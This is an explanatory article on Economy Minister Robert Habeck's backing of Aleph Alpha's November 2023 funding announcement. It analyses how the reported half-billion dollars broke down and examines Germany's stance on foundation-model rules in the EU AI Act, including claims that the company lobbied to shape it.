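# Robert Habeck's backing of Aleph Alpha at its November 2023 funding announcement

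## Why the German economy ministry wanted a German AI model, 2019 to autumn 2023

Robert Habeck, a Green party politician, was Germany's vice-chancellor and minister for economic affairs and climate action in 2023. On 6 November he stood beside the founder of Aleph Alpha, a young AI company from Heidelberg, as it announced more than $500 million in funding. Aleph Alpha built large language models, which process and generate text, and sold businesses and public authorities access to them. Officials in Habeck's ministry had argued for months that German industry risked depending on American models, and Aleph Alpha was one of the few German developers they could name.

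Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in 2019. They were veterans of Apple and the consultancy Deloitte, Bergen (2024) reported for Bloomberg in *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement*. Investors put in €5.3 million in November 2020 and another €23 million in July 2021, with the venture capital firms Earlybird, Lakestar and UVC Partners leading the second round. In the press release for that round, *Aleph Alpha secures €23 Million Series A funding* (UVC Partners, 2021), the company promised text models like GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI had released a year earlier, and computing infrastructure inside the EU to train them on. It released its own model, Luminous, in April 2022. Luminous worked in five languages and could take in images as well as text. The city of Heidelberg used the company's technology for a digital assistant that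 answers residents' questions.

### What a foundation model is and why training one is expensive

Luminous is a foundation model, a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data and others can adapt to many uses. Researchers at Stanford University proposed the term in August 2021. German officials mostly called such models "large AI models". Much of what they knew about them came from *Große KI-Modelle für Deutschland* (2023), a feasibility study that Habeck's ministry had commissioned from KI Bundesverband, the country's AI industry association.

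Training has two stages. In pre-training, the developer cuts an enormous body of text into short pieces called tokens, has the model predict missing or following tokens, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the right token more probable. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so the developer can use almost any digital text of decent quality. The second stage, fine-tuning, adapts the model to a particular job with comparatively few examples and a small fraction of the computing used in pre-training. A company may therefore be eager to use a foundation model but prefer to fine-tune an existing one rather than train its own.

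The first stage accounts for most of the expense. Models reliably improve when developers increase parameters, data and computing together, and some abilities appear only at large scale. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters responded correctly to written instructions about 20% of the time, while the full version, with 175 billion, did so more than 60% of the time. Google trained its PaLM model on 780 billion tokens, about 25 times the text of Wikipedia.

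The KI Bundesverband estimated that a suitable German machine would need roughly 4,500 graphics processors with very fast connections between them. The hardware would cost €260 million, about nine times what Aleph Alpha had raised by 2021. Four years of operation would bring the total to about €380 million, with electricity the largest running cost. Such a machine could train a model of GPT-3's size in one to one and a half weeks, but developers at the frontier would still need it all year round because they try many architectures and training methods before one succeeds. Germany's public supercomputers were no substitute, since the necessary computations would have occupied the strongest of them for almost two years.

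### The study behind the ministry's figures

The association had started its campaign for such a computing centre in 2021, under the name LEAM (Large European AI Models), and published the study on 24 January 2023. The study's best-known figures come from a count of 125 foundation models that appeared from 2017 onwards, of which 73% came from the United States and 15% from China. These are shares of published models, so they do not measure quality or use. Luminous was the only German model in the charts. The KI Bundesverband placed it among the models that extended existing designs, noted that the European ones arrived 15 to 24 months after GPT-3, and saw no sign yet that European research was catching up with the leaders.

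Its profile of Aleph Alpha was more favourable and relied partly on the company's own statements. According to the profile, the largest version of Luminous had twice as many parameters as OpenAI's best offering. Parameter count alone is weak evidence of quality, since data and computing have to grow with it. The ministry already had a connection to the company through OpenGPT-X, a project to build open European language models that the ministry funded from January 2022. Aleph Alpha and the KI Bundesverband were both among the project's eleven partners.

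It is harder to tell how much German business wanted European models. The association sent a questionnaire to 373 members and 25 other contacts, and 71 firms answered. About two-thirds of these used foundation models or intended to. Among the AI firms that did not yet work with them, about 58% said they would need lower costs, and as many wanted open-source models, while only 25% cited a lack of European ones. Interviews with managers at large companies gave more support to the case for European models. These companies wanted to adapt existing foundation models with their own data rather than build their own models, but compliance rules often stopped them because the data would have had to leave the European Economic Area.

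### The ministry's briefing of April 2023

Much of this material went into the ministry's own papers. *KI-Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen* (2023) is a briefing that officials at the ministry (BMWK) wrote on 18 April for two state secretaries, who rank below the minister. The two were due to host a 45-minute video conference with company leaders on 20 April.

The officials repeated the 73% and the 15%, then compared Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI with Aleph Alpha's €28 million of venture capital. They listed private AI investment in 2022 as $47 billion in the United States, $13 billion in China, $4 billion in Britain and $2 billion in Germany. The list left out Israel and South Korea, which also came ahead of Germany, with a little over $3 billion each, in the underlying Stanford data reproduced in a later parliamentary paper by the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2024).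 The briefing also overstated a survey result. It said that two-thirds of AI companies were already working with foundation models, but the survey's two-thirds included those that only intended to use them.

The officials feared that German firms would have to turn to American suppliers. The firms would lose part of the value chain and have to share their data, including sensitive business data. Because the models were proprietary, switching to another supplier would be difficult (lock-in). People trained in Germany would leave for jobs abroad. Without its own models, the country would also have less influence over the models' quality, how well they handled German and how well they fit the AI Act, the EU regulation then under negotiation. In closing remarks drafted for the state secretaries, the officials warned that German companies might end up merely using products from large US corporations,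 which would then set the rules.

Of these worries, the loss of value creation and talent is the clearest reason to want a developer in Germany, and it is a matter of industrial policy more than of security. Data can stay on a customer's own servers if the model runs there, whoever trained it. Lock-in depends largely on licences and technical design, so a closed German model could lock in its customers as much as a closed American one. The KI Bundesverband wanted open-source models.

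The officials called the threat to Germany's digital sovereignty acute, in nearly the same words that the KI Bundesverband (2023) had used in its January press release. But less than four weeks earlier, the government had rejected the view that a lack of computing capacity acutely threatened digital sovereignty in AI. It did so in the Bundesregierung's *Initiative LEAM des Bundesverbandes Künstliche Intelligenz*, a written answer to members of parliament that the same ministry sent on 24 March 2023. The two statements are compatible, because the earlier one concerned computing capacity and the later one concerned dependence on American models. Still, although the ministry had decent evidence about who was making the models, the government conceded in the same answer that it did not know how much German companies used American ones, or why.

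### Moving the boards without public money

Habeck had taken up the subject himself on 21 February 2023, at his regular roundtable with companies in the DAX, the index of Germany's forty leading listed firms. Officials concluded from company representatives' remarks there that in many firms, nobody above the chief technology officer or head of AI understood the importance of large AI models, and that these managers had limited influence on investment decisions. The first aim of the April meeting was therefore to win over top executives. The state secretaries were to tell them that investing was in their companies' own interest, and that the "window of opportunity" for catching up was open but would close.

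BMWK officials advised the state secretaries to avoid discussing the state's contribution if possible, and to respond only if a guest raised it, because it was doubtful whether the budget had any money for it. The feasibility study had recommended public co-financing and a coordinating role for the state, and the ministry was still examining both. In March, the government had told parliament that the association's earlier estimate of €300 million for a computing centre was plausible, but had not promised any of the money. For comparison, the research ministry was providing €55 million up to 2025 for four AI service centres, which offer computing power and advice to universities and businesses.

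The choice of guests fits this aim. In a memo of 13 April 2023, *Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen (Einladung, Teilnehmer, Agenda)*, BMWK officials proposed inviting top executives from ten DAX companies whose specialists already sat in the AI working group of the BDI, the main federation of German industry. They also proposed inviting "relevant" start-ups, such as Merantix Momentum, Lengoo and Aleph Alpha. Merantix Momentum had worked on the feasibility study, and the KI Bundesverband was to open the meeting with a short talk, so some of those making the case for investment also had an interest in it. It is uncertain whether Aleph Alpha took part. In the public copy of BMWK's draft guest list, *Vorschlag für eine Teilnehmerliste KI-Roundtable am 20. April*, every company except Siemens and Siemens Healthineers is blacked out.

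In the memo, the officials also recommended that the ministry publicise its engagement, given the heavy press coverage of AI, with a press release and social media posts straight after the meeting. They wanted these to include few specifics, to keep the conversation confidential.

Habeck's appearance in November may well have been the same policy carried out more publicly, with a ministry short of money for AI models giving private investors its attention instead. This is an inference, since the officials addressed both memos to state secretaries and mentioned no funding round for Aleph Alpha in either.

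### What "sovereign AI" meant

Broadly, sovereign AI is AI that a country or company can run and control without depending on foreign suppliers or foreign law. In 2023 people used the phrase in several narrower senses, often without saying which they meant.

In its March answer, the federal government defined digital sovereignty as the ability of states, or communities of states, to play their part in the digital world independently and securely. It ruled out self-sufficiency and protectionism as goals. It also named Luminous as an existing alternative to American and Chinese models, but admitted that suppliers from outside Europe dominated the market. The April briefing contains a narrower idea, based more on national origin, that Germany needs its own foundation models.

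Aleph Alpha treated sovereignty mainly as something it could sell to customers. In 2021 it promised clients control over their data and over the values a model follows, as well as training on computers in the EU. In its November 2023 announcement, it still addressed companies and public bodies "seeking to retain independence" and to secure their data.

The Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT, a German research centre for government technology, used more technical criteria. It judged the risk to sovereignty manageable if a public authority runs its language models mostly on its own hardware, can replace them with low to moderate effort, and does not depend on any outside provider to run the application. An American model with freely downloadable weights could meet these criteria, but a German model available only through its maker's servers probably would not.

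These differences mattered little as long as Aleph Alpha seemed to offer most of what was wanted. It was German, trained its own models, and promised customers control of their data. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, politicians and investors looked for a European counterpart, and Andrulis was soon meeting senior members of the government. Ludwig Ensthaler of 468 Capital, the company's first investor, later said that this attention "needed a target" and that Aleph Alpha was that target, Bergen reported.

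Aleph Alpha was still small. It had a team of 50 at the start of 2023, according to its profile in the feasibility study, and 61 by the November announcement, according to The Next Web's *How Europe is racing to resolve its AI sovereignty woes* (2023). The same article put OpenAI's workforce at 1,200 and its funding at more than €11 billion.

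## The announcement of 6 November 2023 and what the money consisted of

Aleph Alpha announced its new funding on Monday, 6 November 2023, at the representative office of its home state, Baden-Württemberg, in Berlin. The photograph in its press release (Aleph Alpha, 2023) shows eight people: Habeck, Andrulis, managers from five of the investors, and Florian Stegmann, who ran the state premier's office. Habeck's appearance showed support for the investors as well as the founder.

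### What Habeck and Andrulis said

Habeck mainly argued that Europe needed AI companies as well as AI rules. The Next Web quoted him as calling "our own sovereignty in the AI sector" extremely important. He added, "If Europe has the best regulation but no European companies, we haven't won much."

Habeck also called the company an "incredible success story", according to a report by the German news agency dpa that the news site Aussiedlerbote republished in English as *Half a billion for AI start-up Aleph Alpha*. He warned against reducing the discussion of AI to safety. He said there had been too little talk of what AI made possible at the summit the British government had hosted at Bletchley Park the week before, and that Europe now had to "really step on the gas". He saw the best prospects where Germany already had expertise and data, as in mechanical engineering, robotics and telecommunications.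 These quotations come from English-language reports, so no conclusion should depend heavily on a single adjective.

Habeck evidently used "sovereignty" to mean simply having European developers, much as his officials had in April. Andrulis used it to mean control for his customers, who would choose their own infrastructure and could run the software on their own premises.

Andrulis also asked politicians not to overdo the coming regulation of AI. "We also need a few more field players, not just referees," he said. Habeck made a similar complaint, although he did not reject any particular rule in the remarks the two outlets quoted.

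Those remarks do not contain the word "champion", which was later applied to the company. "National champion" is Bergen's own phrase, from September 2024. The business magazine Capital used "European champion" when summarising Andrulis's account of his company, and dpa called it a "flagship start-up". Some of the press was far more enthusiastic than the minister had been. After the announcement, the business newspaper Handelsblatt put Andrulis on its cover under a headline saying, in effect, that all of Europe should hope he succeeded. Ludwig Ensthaler, the company's first investor, told Bergen he had wondered whether it was a joke.

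### The investors and their reasons

The company described the deal as its Series B, a start-up's second major round of outside investment after its seed funding. Seven new investors took part, and three of them led the round:

- Innovation Park Artificial Intelligence (Ipai), an AI research and business park in Heilbronn that the Dieter Schwarz Foundation supports
- Bosch Ventures, the venture capital arm of the industrial group Bosch
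- the companies of the Schwarz Group, the retail group that owns Lidl and Kaufland

The other four were the software company SAP, the American computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Burda Principal Investments and the Berlin firm Christ&Company Consulting. Some earlier investors also put in more money.

Andrulis said at the press conference that the company had worked with all of these investors before, and several had products to sell alongside its models. The Schwarz Group wanted AI that met European data protection standards and that it could use along its whole supply chain, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a statement from its IT division, Schwarz Digits. Rolf Schumann, the division's co-chief executive, called the technology a good match for the cloud and security services the division sold to outside customers. Bosch announced a collaboration as well as investing.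 Tanja Rückert, a member of its board of management, compared generative AI's potential effect on industry to that of the computer and called developing it crucial for Europe's technological sovereignty.

HPE was both a supplier and a reseller. Aleph Alpha trained Luminous on an HPE supercomputer, and in June HPE had chosen Luminous as the foundation of a new cloud service. In *Sovereign and trustworthy AI is at the core*, HPE executive Hotard (2023) wrote that benchmarks had proven Luminous equal to the world's leading models, a claim that helped HPE sell its own service. He also mentioned a joint project for an unnamed "federal government agency", which was using Luminous on its own premises to analyse and summarise documents critical for national security.

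In April, the economy ministry had hoped to win over top executives of DAX companies, but SAP was the only DAX company among the seven new investors. Its contribution was probably modest. *German AI Startup Aleph Alpha to Get Backing from Intel, SAP* (Anishchuk, 2023) cited a June Handelsblatt report that put it at around €10 million. In July, SAP had announced investments in Aleph Alpha and two North American developers, Anthropic and Cohere, so it was not relying on Aleph Alpha alone.

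### What made up the half-billion

In its press release, Aleph Alpha wrote that it had "raised more than 500 million US Dollars". Further down, it said the total included a substantial investment in applied research by Ipai and "commitments for joint business development". These commitments included "preconsumption licenses", apparently licences that the investors agreed to buy in advance. The company did not give an amount for any of these components, as Bloomberg News noted the same day in *German Giants Pour Over $500 Million Into AI Startup Aleph Alpha* (2023).

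In July 2024, eight months after the announcement, the company disclosed a breakdown of the money to the start-up news site Gründerszene, which The Decoder's *German AI startup Aleph Alpha breaks down $500 million investment package* (2024) reported in English. The total was €470 million: €300 million for research, €110 million in equity (money paid for shares) and €60 million in promised orders. Bergen later gave the same amounts for research and equity. He described the research money as a ten-year grant from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, and the remainder as revenue guarantees from the investors.

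Press reports in November converted the dollar total to between €460 million and €486 million. Silicon Canals equated $500 million with about €467 million, which implies a rate of about $1.07 to the euro. The table uses that rate throughout.

| Component | Euros | Dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | €300 million | $321 million | 64% |
| Equity | €110 million | $118 million | 23% |
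| Promised purchases | €60 million | $64 million | 13% |
| Total | €470 million | $503 million | 100% |

Aleph Alpha's later accounts support the equity figure of €110 million. The group's balance sheet, *Konzernbilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, shows a capital reserve of €138.5 million at the end of 2024, which is roughly what shareholders had paid in above the face value of their shares. The 2020 and 2021 rounds plus €110 million add up to almost the same amount, €138.3 million, so the equity was very probably real cash.

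The $118 million in equity was respectable for a German start-up but small for a developer of foundation models. The French company Mistral, only months old, had raised $113 million in its first round, and Amazon had just agreed to invest $4 billion in Anthropic.

### What each kind of money allowed the company to do

A company can spend equity funding on almost anything, including computing, sales staff or covering losses. In return, its existing owners give up part of the company.

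Owners give up no shares for a research grant, but the company can spend it only on research, not on a sales team. Spread evenly over ten years, this grant came to €30 million a year. That is less than a third of the yearly cost of the computing centre that the KI Bundesverband had proposed, which works out at about €95 million.

According to The Decoder, the entire grant went to Aleph Alpha Research rather than to Aleph Alpha itself. Co-founder Samuel Weinbach led Aleph Alpha Research with Yasser Jadidi. The Decoder called it a research subsidiary, but also reported that it belonged to the non-profit Ipai Foundation. Aleph Alpha had an exclusive licence to commercialise the results, so it gained research that it did not have to pay for. The company said that the money came without conditions.

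A promised purchase is future revenue, and the seller normally has to bear the cost of delivering something for it, which leaves only the margin for other uses. Guaranteed orders still make planning easier, and €60 million was a large sum for a company that sold less than €1 million worth of products and services in 2023. The orders are weaker as evidence of demand, because the customers were also shareholders with an interest in the company's success.

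Almost two-thirds of the total came from one foundation, set up by the billionaire behind the Schwarz Group, and the group's companies invested as well, although Aleph Alpha had called its backers a "broad consortium". According to Bergen, the arrangement tied Aleph Alpha's research to the Schwarz Group.

Much of this money was not new in November, either. Ipai and Aleph Alpha had announced a research partnership that summer, and Startbase's *Aleph Alpha and Ipai establish strategic partnership for AI research* includes a statement by Volker Wissing, the federal minister for digital affairs. Germany Trade & Invest's *Heilbronn Seeks to Become Europe’s Biggest AI Ecosystem* (2023), published at the end of August, mentioned a nine-figure investment, but for the research park as a whole. Handelsblatt reported that summer that more than €300 million would flow over ten years and that Aleph Alpha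 would benefit "indirectly". It also reported that the partners meant to publish their joint findings so that other companies could use them. That is hard to reconcile with an exclusive licence, unless the licence covered software and the publications covered only the science behind it.

### The missing valuation and the Intel offer

Aleph Alpha did not announce its valuation with the funding, as start-ups often do with large rounds, and still had not by September 2024. Andre Retterath, who chaired its board, told Bergen that the deal's unusual structure made a valuation hard to calculate, and called the deal "the most attractive" he had seen in generative AI.

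An investor who also promises to buy licences may accept a different share price from one who only puts in cash. But the equity still had a price, and anyone who knows the number of shares can work out the company's value from it. The German journalist Thomas Knüwer reported in June 2024, citing a source with access to the term sheet, that investors had received about 20% of the shares for about $100 million. This implies a value of about $500 million (The Decoder gave a range up to $625 million). A year earlier, Handelsblatt had reported a planned valuation of around €450 million, or $480 million. If the whole half-billion dollars announced had bought 20% of the shares, the company would have been worth $2.5 billion, so a reader who took the headline at face value could easily have thought it several times as valuable as it was.

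Under the June plan, according to the Handelsblatt report that Anishchuk cited, Intel was to lead a round of more than €100 million, contributing €25 million itself, and Nvidia was to take part. Neither chipmaker was on the list of new investors in November. The Next Web counted the June plan as a separate, completed round, but the balance sheet rules out another €100 million.

Aleph Alpha turned down a financing offer from Intel to concentrate on domestic investors, people familiar with the plans told Bergen. Andrulis would not discuss the offer, and Intel declined to comment. Andrulis did say that he preferred a deal that did not require the company to buy computing resources from its investors, and that it had chosen backers who imposed no "strategic limitations". The two explanations are compatible, and American ownership as such was evidently not the obstacle, because Aleph Alpha accepted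 investment from HPE, though The Next Web described HPE's contribution as small.

### The dispute over how the company presented the round

Knüwer was the first to challenge the headline figure at length. He argued that investors in a financing round exchange capital for shares, whereas licence purchases are revenue. He also found the German press release vaguer than the English one because it used the terms "contributions" and "investment package". He criticised journalists for repeating the half-billion figure without checking it, and The Decoder admitted that it had done so too.

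Capital followed in July 2024 with an article based on internal documents, republished in English by Aussiedlerbote as *Aleph Alpha's alleged 500-million financing and the background*. It reported that investors had put in less than €110 million in cash and that the company had around €108 million in the bank at the end of 2023. In a presentation for investors, the company had sought only $100 million. The tech analyst Philipp Klöckner called the announcement "a big PR stunt" and said it had shown that Germany could not mobilise such sums, the opposite of what was intended.

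The bank balance is weaker evidence than it seems, because a ten-year grant to a separate research company would not have been in Aleph Alpha's account at the end of 2023, even if it was genuine. The investor presentation is stronger evidence. Aleph Alpha raised slightly more equity than it had asked for in that presentation, but announced more than four times as much.

Early in 2024 Andrulis had told the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung that the money would "flow completely" and that computing power or similar contributions had not inflated the total. American developers often receive computing power from their investors, and Aleph Alpha's breakdown lists none, but promised licence purchases inflate a total in much the same way. When Knüwer's criticism appeared, the company declined to comment. Its spokesperson referred Capital to the earlier Handelsblatt report on the research money and to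 a Financial Times report from November 2023 that had already put equity at only a quarter of the total.

The company had not kept the structure secret. The press release mentioned each kind of money, and the Financial Times reported the approximate share of equity that same month. The critics are right that the headline and the word "raised" gave most people a different impression. The dpa report, for instance, described Ipai as a venture capitalist and suggested that the new money should enable Aleph Alpha to compete with OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

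### Federal money and what the ministry knew

None of the seven new investors was a federal body, and there is no sign of federal money in the round. Companies that lobby the German parliament or government must disclose public grants in an official register. In Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), Aleph Alpha declared that it had received no grants above €10,000 in 2023, although it was a partner in OpenGPT-X, which the economy ministry funded. It declared the same for 2024 in Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026).

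The declarations cover only Aleph Alpha GmbH, not Aleph Alpha Research. Government contracts are payments for services and would not count as grants. Ipai, which Germany Trade & Invest described as semi-public, may also have had some public money in it, but Bergen attributed the €300 million to the private foundation alone.

No published source shows whether Habeck or his officials knew how the total was divided. They could have learned the outline, because the press release listed the components and a cabinet colleague had publicly supported the Ipai partnership months before. Habeck cited no sum in the remarks the press quoted, and he did not need one to argue that Europe should have its own AI companies. His appearance may still have made the half-billion figure more credible to journalists who had no breakdown to check it against.

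## Germany's position on the AI Act and the dispute over Aleph Alpha's influence

When Habeck argued on 6 November that good regulation was not enough without European companies, negotiators in Brussels were still trying to finish the AI Act. The Act was in trilogue, the closed negotiations in which the European Parliament, the Council of member states and the Commission agree on the final text of an EU law. One of the hardest open questions was whether the Act should impose duties on the developers of foundation models, or only on companies that put such models to a particular use. Germany and Aleph Alpha both wanted to regulate uses, and critics concluded that the government was protecting the company.

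### Regulating models or regulating uses

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by what people do with it. It would have banned a few uses, set strict rules for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and set few or no rules for most others. Foundation models fit badly into this scheme because the same model can summarise recipes or job applications, and its developer may not know how it will be used.

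*Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) describes how the drafts' treatment of general-purpose AI changed. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, wanted to cover general-purpose AI only when someone sold or used it for a purpose the Act already regulated. France, the next chair, proposed duties for systems that could serve high-risk purposes, and the Czech presidency proposed applying all the high-risk requirements to them. In June 2023 the Parliament added Article 28b, with binding duties for every foundation model regardless of its use.

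After the trilogue meeting of 24 October, a compromise seemed close. The Parliament gave up uniform rules and accepted tiers, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. Spain, which then chaired the Council, circulated a draft on 5 November, the day before Aleph Alpha's announcement. The draft would have required every developer to document its model's performance and limits and to show compliance with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them in an EU database, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits.

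The negotiators had not agreed on which models counted as the most powerful. The Council wanted the Commission to decide within 18 months of the law taking effect, while the Parliament wanted the criteria in the law itself. Kohn and van Neerven expected the upper tier to affect mainly the leading developers, most of them outside Europe.

### What the German government did, October 2023 to February 2024

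In October, after French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives to discuss cooperation on AI, Habeck said, "We need an innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI." The quote is reported by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. At the Bletchley Park summit in early November, he pressed for the leaders' summary to mention AI's opportunities at the start. He also raised the issue of open-source models, whose openness can be a security weakness.

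Members of the Bundestag knew of the government's position on foundation models before the talks in Brussels stalled. On 8 November the digital committee debated a motion by the Left party whose proposals included classing all foundation models as high-risk. According to the minutes, the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023), Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the liberal FDP thanked the government for addressing foundation models in its official position. He warned that a high-risk label would drive their development out of Europe. The five other party groups voted the motion down.

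Despite that vote, some of the five wanted models to be regulated. Tabea Rößner of the Greens, Habeck's party, asked for a balanced and flexible solution and supported her colleagues in the European Parliament, who favoured a graded approach. The Social Democrat Parsa Marvi wanted the Act to make developers disclose their use of copyrighted training data. Both parties belonged to the governing coalition, so some coalition members were closer to the European Parliament's position than the government was.

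The talks then broke down in a technical meeting, held on 9 November according to Kohn and van Neerven and on 10 November according to other accounts. Germany, France and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives left two hours early because there was nothing more to discuss. Habeck's October statement and the committee debate show that Germany's opposition had been building for some time. Kohn and van Neerven call the three countries' position a sudden U-turn, which it may have been for the negotiators.

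On 15 November the committee questioned the government. Anna Christmann, the economy ministry's commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups, said that Germany wanted to separate the development of a model from its application. The Act's main rules should cover application, she said, and development should be subject only to transparency rules and some general information duties. She added that there was agreement on having transparency rules. Benjamin Brake of the digital ministry said that the economy and justice ministries led on the Act, while his own handled the parallel G7 talks. Habeck therefore shared responsibility for the position with the justice minister, Marco Buschmann, whose party, the FDP, was openly hostile to strict rules.

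At the same session, Joana Cotar, a member without a party group, raised Yoshua Bengio's accusation that Germany and France were endangering the Act to support national champions such as Aleph Alpha. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, was due to chair the expert panel set up at Bletchley. Christmann replied that the government wanted to conclude the talks quickly and secure the best conditions for those developing AI models in Europe, and that this was its only position. As recorded in the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), she did not name the company or deny that it had influenced the government.

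On 18 November the press reported that Germany, France and Italy had proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct in a joint non-paper, an informal position document. Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing a model's abilities and limits, but would face no sanctions at first. This was weaker than what Christmann had described three days earlier, because a transparency rule without a penalty depends largely on the developer's goodwill. The dispute was still unresolved when Habeck attended the government's digital summit in Jena on 20 and 21 November.

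The Commission had proposed a compromise on 19 November that kept the tiers, replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and reduced the basic duties largely to model cards. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, rejected the three governments' plan. He argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which the Parliament was asking for anyway.

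On 7 December, during the final negotiations, an expert at a briefing by the Science Media Center (2023) said two tiers of binding rules for AI models were very likely. The negotiators reached a deal with two tiers on 8 December, after about 36 hours of talks.

Germany still hesitated to approve the Act. On 26 January 2024 the KI Bundesverband (2024), to which Aleph Alpha belonged, expressed "some astonishment" at the wrangling over the government's approval. It disliked parts of the text, especially the definition of AI, but warned that failure to adopt the Act might do more damage, because the European elections could leave companies uncertain for months. The government approved the Act a few days later, and the member states endorsed it unanimously on 2 February.

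### What the Act requires of model developers

The duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, a year after the Act came into force. Developers must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose a systemic risk.

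Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance with these obligations. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could impose fines from August 2026, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. In July 2025 Aleph Alpha planned to sign the parts on transparency and copyright, according to *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

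| Text | Duties for all models | Additional duties for the most powerful |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | Binding: reducing risks, evaluation with independent experts, documentation, summary of copyrighted training data | None, since there were no tiers |
| Spanish draft, 5 November 2023 | Binding: documentation, proof of copyright compliance | Registration, risk assessment, audits |
| German, French and Italian non-paper, 18 November 2023 | Model cards under codes of conduct, no sanctions at first | None |
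| Commission compromise, 19 November 2023 | Model cards | Monitoring of models with systemic risk |
| Final Act | Binding: documentation, information for customers, copyright policy, summary of training data | Testing, reducing risks, incident reports, cybersecurity |

The final rules are much closer to the Spanish draft than to the non-paper. Germany and its allies delayed the talks and may have softened some duties, but they did not get self-regulation.

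A model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, needed about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the threshold. A model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 9.5 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as PaLM used. Luminous was almost certainly far below the threshold. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that GPT-4 was the only model above it, but developers have since trained many larger ones.

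### The case that the company shaped the position

Most of the evidence comes from two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that often works with it. Corporate Europe Observatory counts 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023, including meetings with Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Habeck and the digital minister, Volker Wissing. In August, Andrulis attended the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg as a guest and met the whole government. LobbyControl also obtained lobbying papers in which the company insisted that the law should regulate applications and not models.

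In *EU-Lobbyreport 2024* (Katzemich, Eschmann and Eberhardt, 2024), LobbyControl writes that Aleph Alpha and the French developer Mistral used privileged access to their governments to free themselves from regulation in time. The two groups rely on each other's research, so their accounts amount to one body of evidence. But their claims about the meetings and the papers are specific, and more useful than their general judgement that the start-ups "tipped the scales".

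Andrulis had also publicly objected to Article 28b, in a detailed *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* for a Bundestag hearing on 24 May 2023. The article would have required developers to show that they had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. He argued that a small company would have to hire or buy expertise in all these fields at an unpredictable cost, whereas American corporations had large numbers of lawyers and were therefore calling for strong regulation. He added that customers were already raising the expected rules in contract negotiations, and that data protection, copyright and climate protection belonged in other laws.

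Parts of this resemble what the government later said. On 8 November, for instance, Christmann told the digital committee that the government saw copyright as a matter for separate regulation. But neither idea was unique to Aleph Alpha, and Corporate Europe Observatory cites no document in which an official attributes the government's position to the company's wishes.

The company's reaction to the deal is weaker evidence of its influence, partly because a company can be content with a law it did little to shape. Andrulis later called the text "fine" and credited "a lot of work" with improving it at the end, which the campaigners treat as an admission of success. But the company's first response, on 12 December 2023, was cooler. Aleph Alpha (2023) "moderately" welcomed the compromise, called the emerging requirements demanding and complained of undefined legal terms that could hurt smaller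 developers.

Aleph Alpha's first entry in the German lobbying register, recorded by the Bundestag (2023) on 17 August, lists the AI Act among its subjects. The company later reported to the Lobbyregister that it spent between €30,001 and €40,000 on lobbying in 2023, and that the work took about a third of one full-time job. The ten largest digital corporations spend more than €42 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, according to Katzemich and colleagues. Aleph Alpha did not get its access by outspending others. Ministers were looking for a German answer to OpenAI, which made them receptive to Andrulis's views and probably less willing to discount them.

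### Other explanations for Germany's position

France had at least as much to do with the joint position, and the evidence of company influence there is stronger. During its Council presidency in 2022, France had extended the draft Act to general-purpose AI. Cédric O, then its minister for digital affairs, said that year that "we need more regulation". By 2023 he was Mistral's main lobbyist and had helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. Mistral had 22 employees, but its representatives dined with President Emmanuel Macron. A founder of another French start-up who also attended wrote that he saw the state announce a policy within a week of his suggesting it. This helps to explain why France changed course and became a powerful ally for Germany, but it does not explain Germany's own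 reasons for taking the position.

The federations of established industry in Germany and France, BDI and MEDEF, also wrote to the negotiators to oppose the two-tier rules, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), published on 17 November. Their members are mostly potential users of foundation models and wanted cheap and plentiful models, whoever made them. The creative industries took the opposite position on the rules because they wanted developers to disclose their training data. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, described the pressure from industry but inferred, without inside information, that Germany's and France's motives probably had to do with Aleph Alpha and Mistral.

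The economy ministry also had its own reasons. Its officials were already warning about dependence on American models in the April 2023 briefing, before the first of the 12 meetings. Aleph Alpha had an indirect link to that briefing, since an association it belonged to supplied much of the material. Still, a ministry that wanted German models would have been wary of new costs for their developers even if Andrulis had never visited.

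Christmann more or less said so when she spoke of the best conditions for those developing models in Europe. Germany had very few such developers, so in practice a policy for them was largely for Aleph Alpha. The company probably strengthened a position the government was already inclined to take and gave it a concrete example to cite. The published evidence does not support the claim that the position originated with the company.

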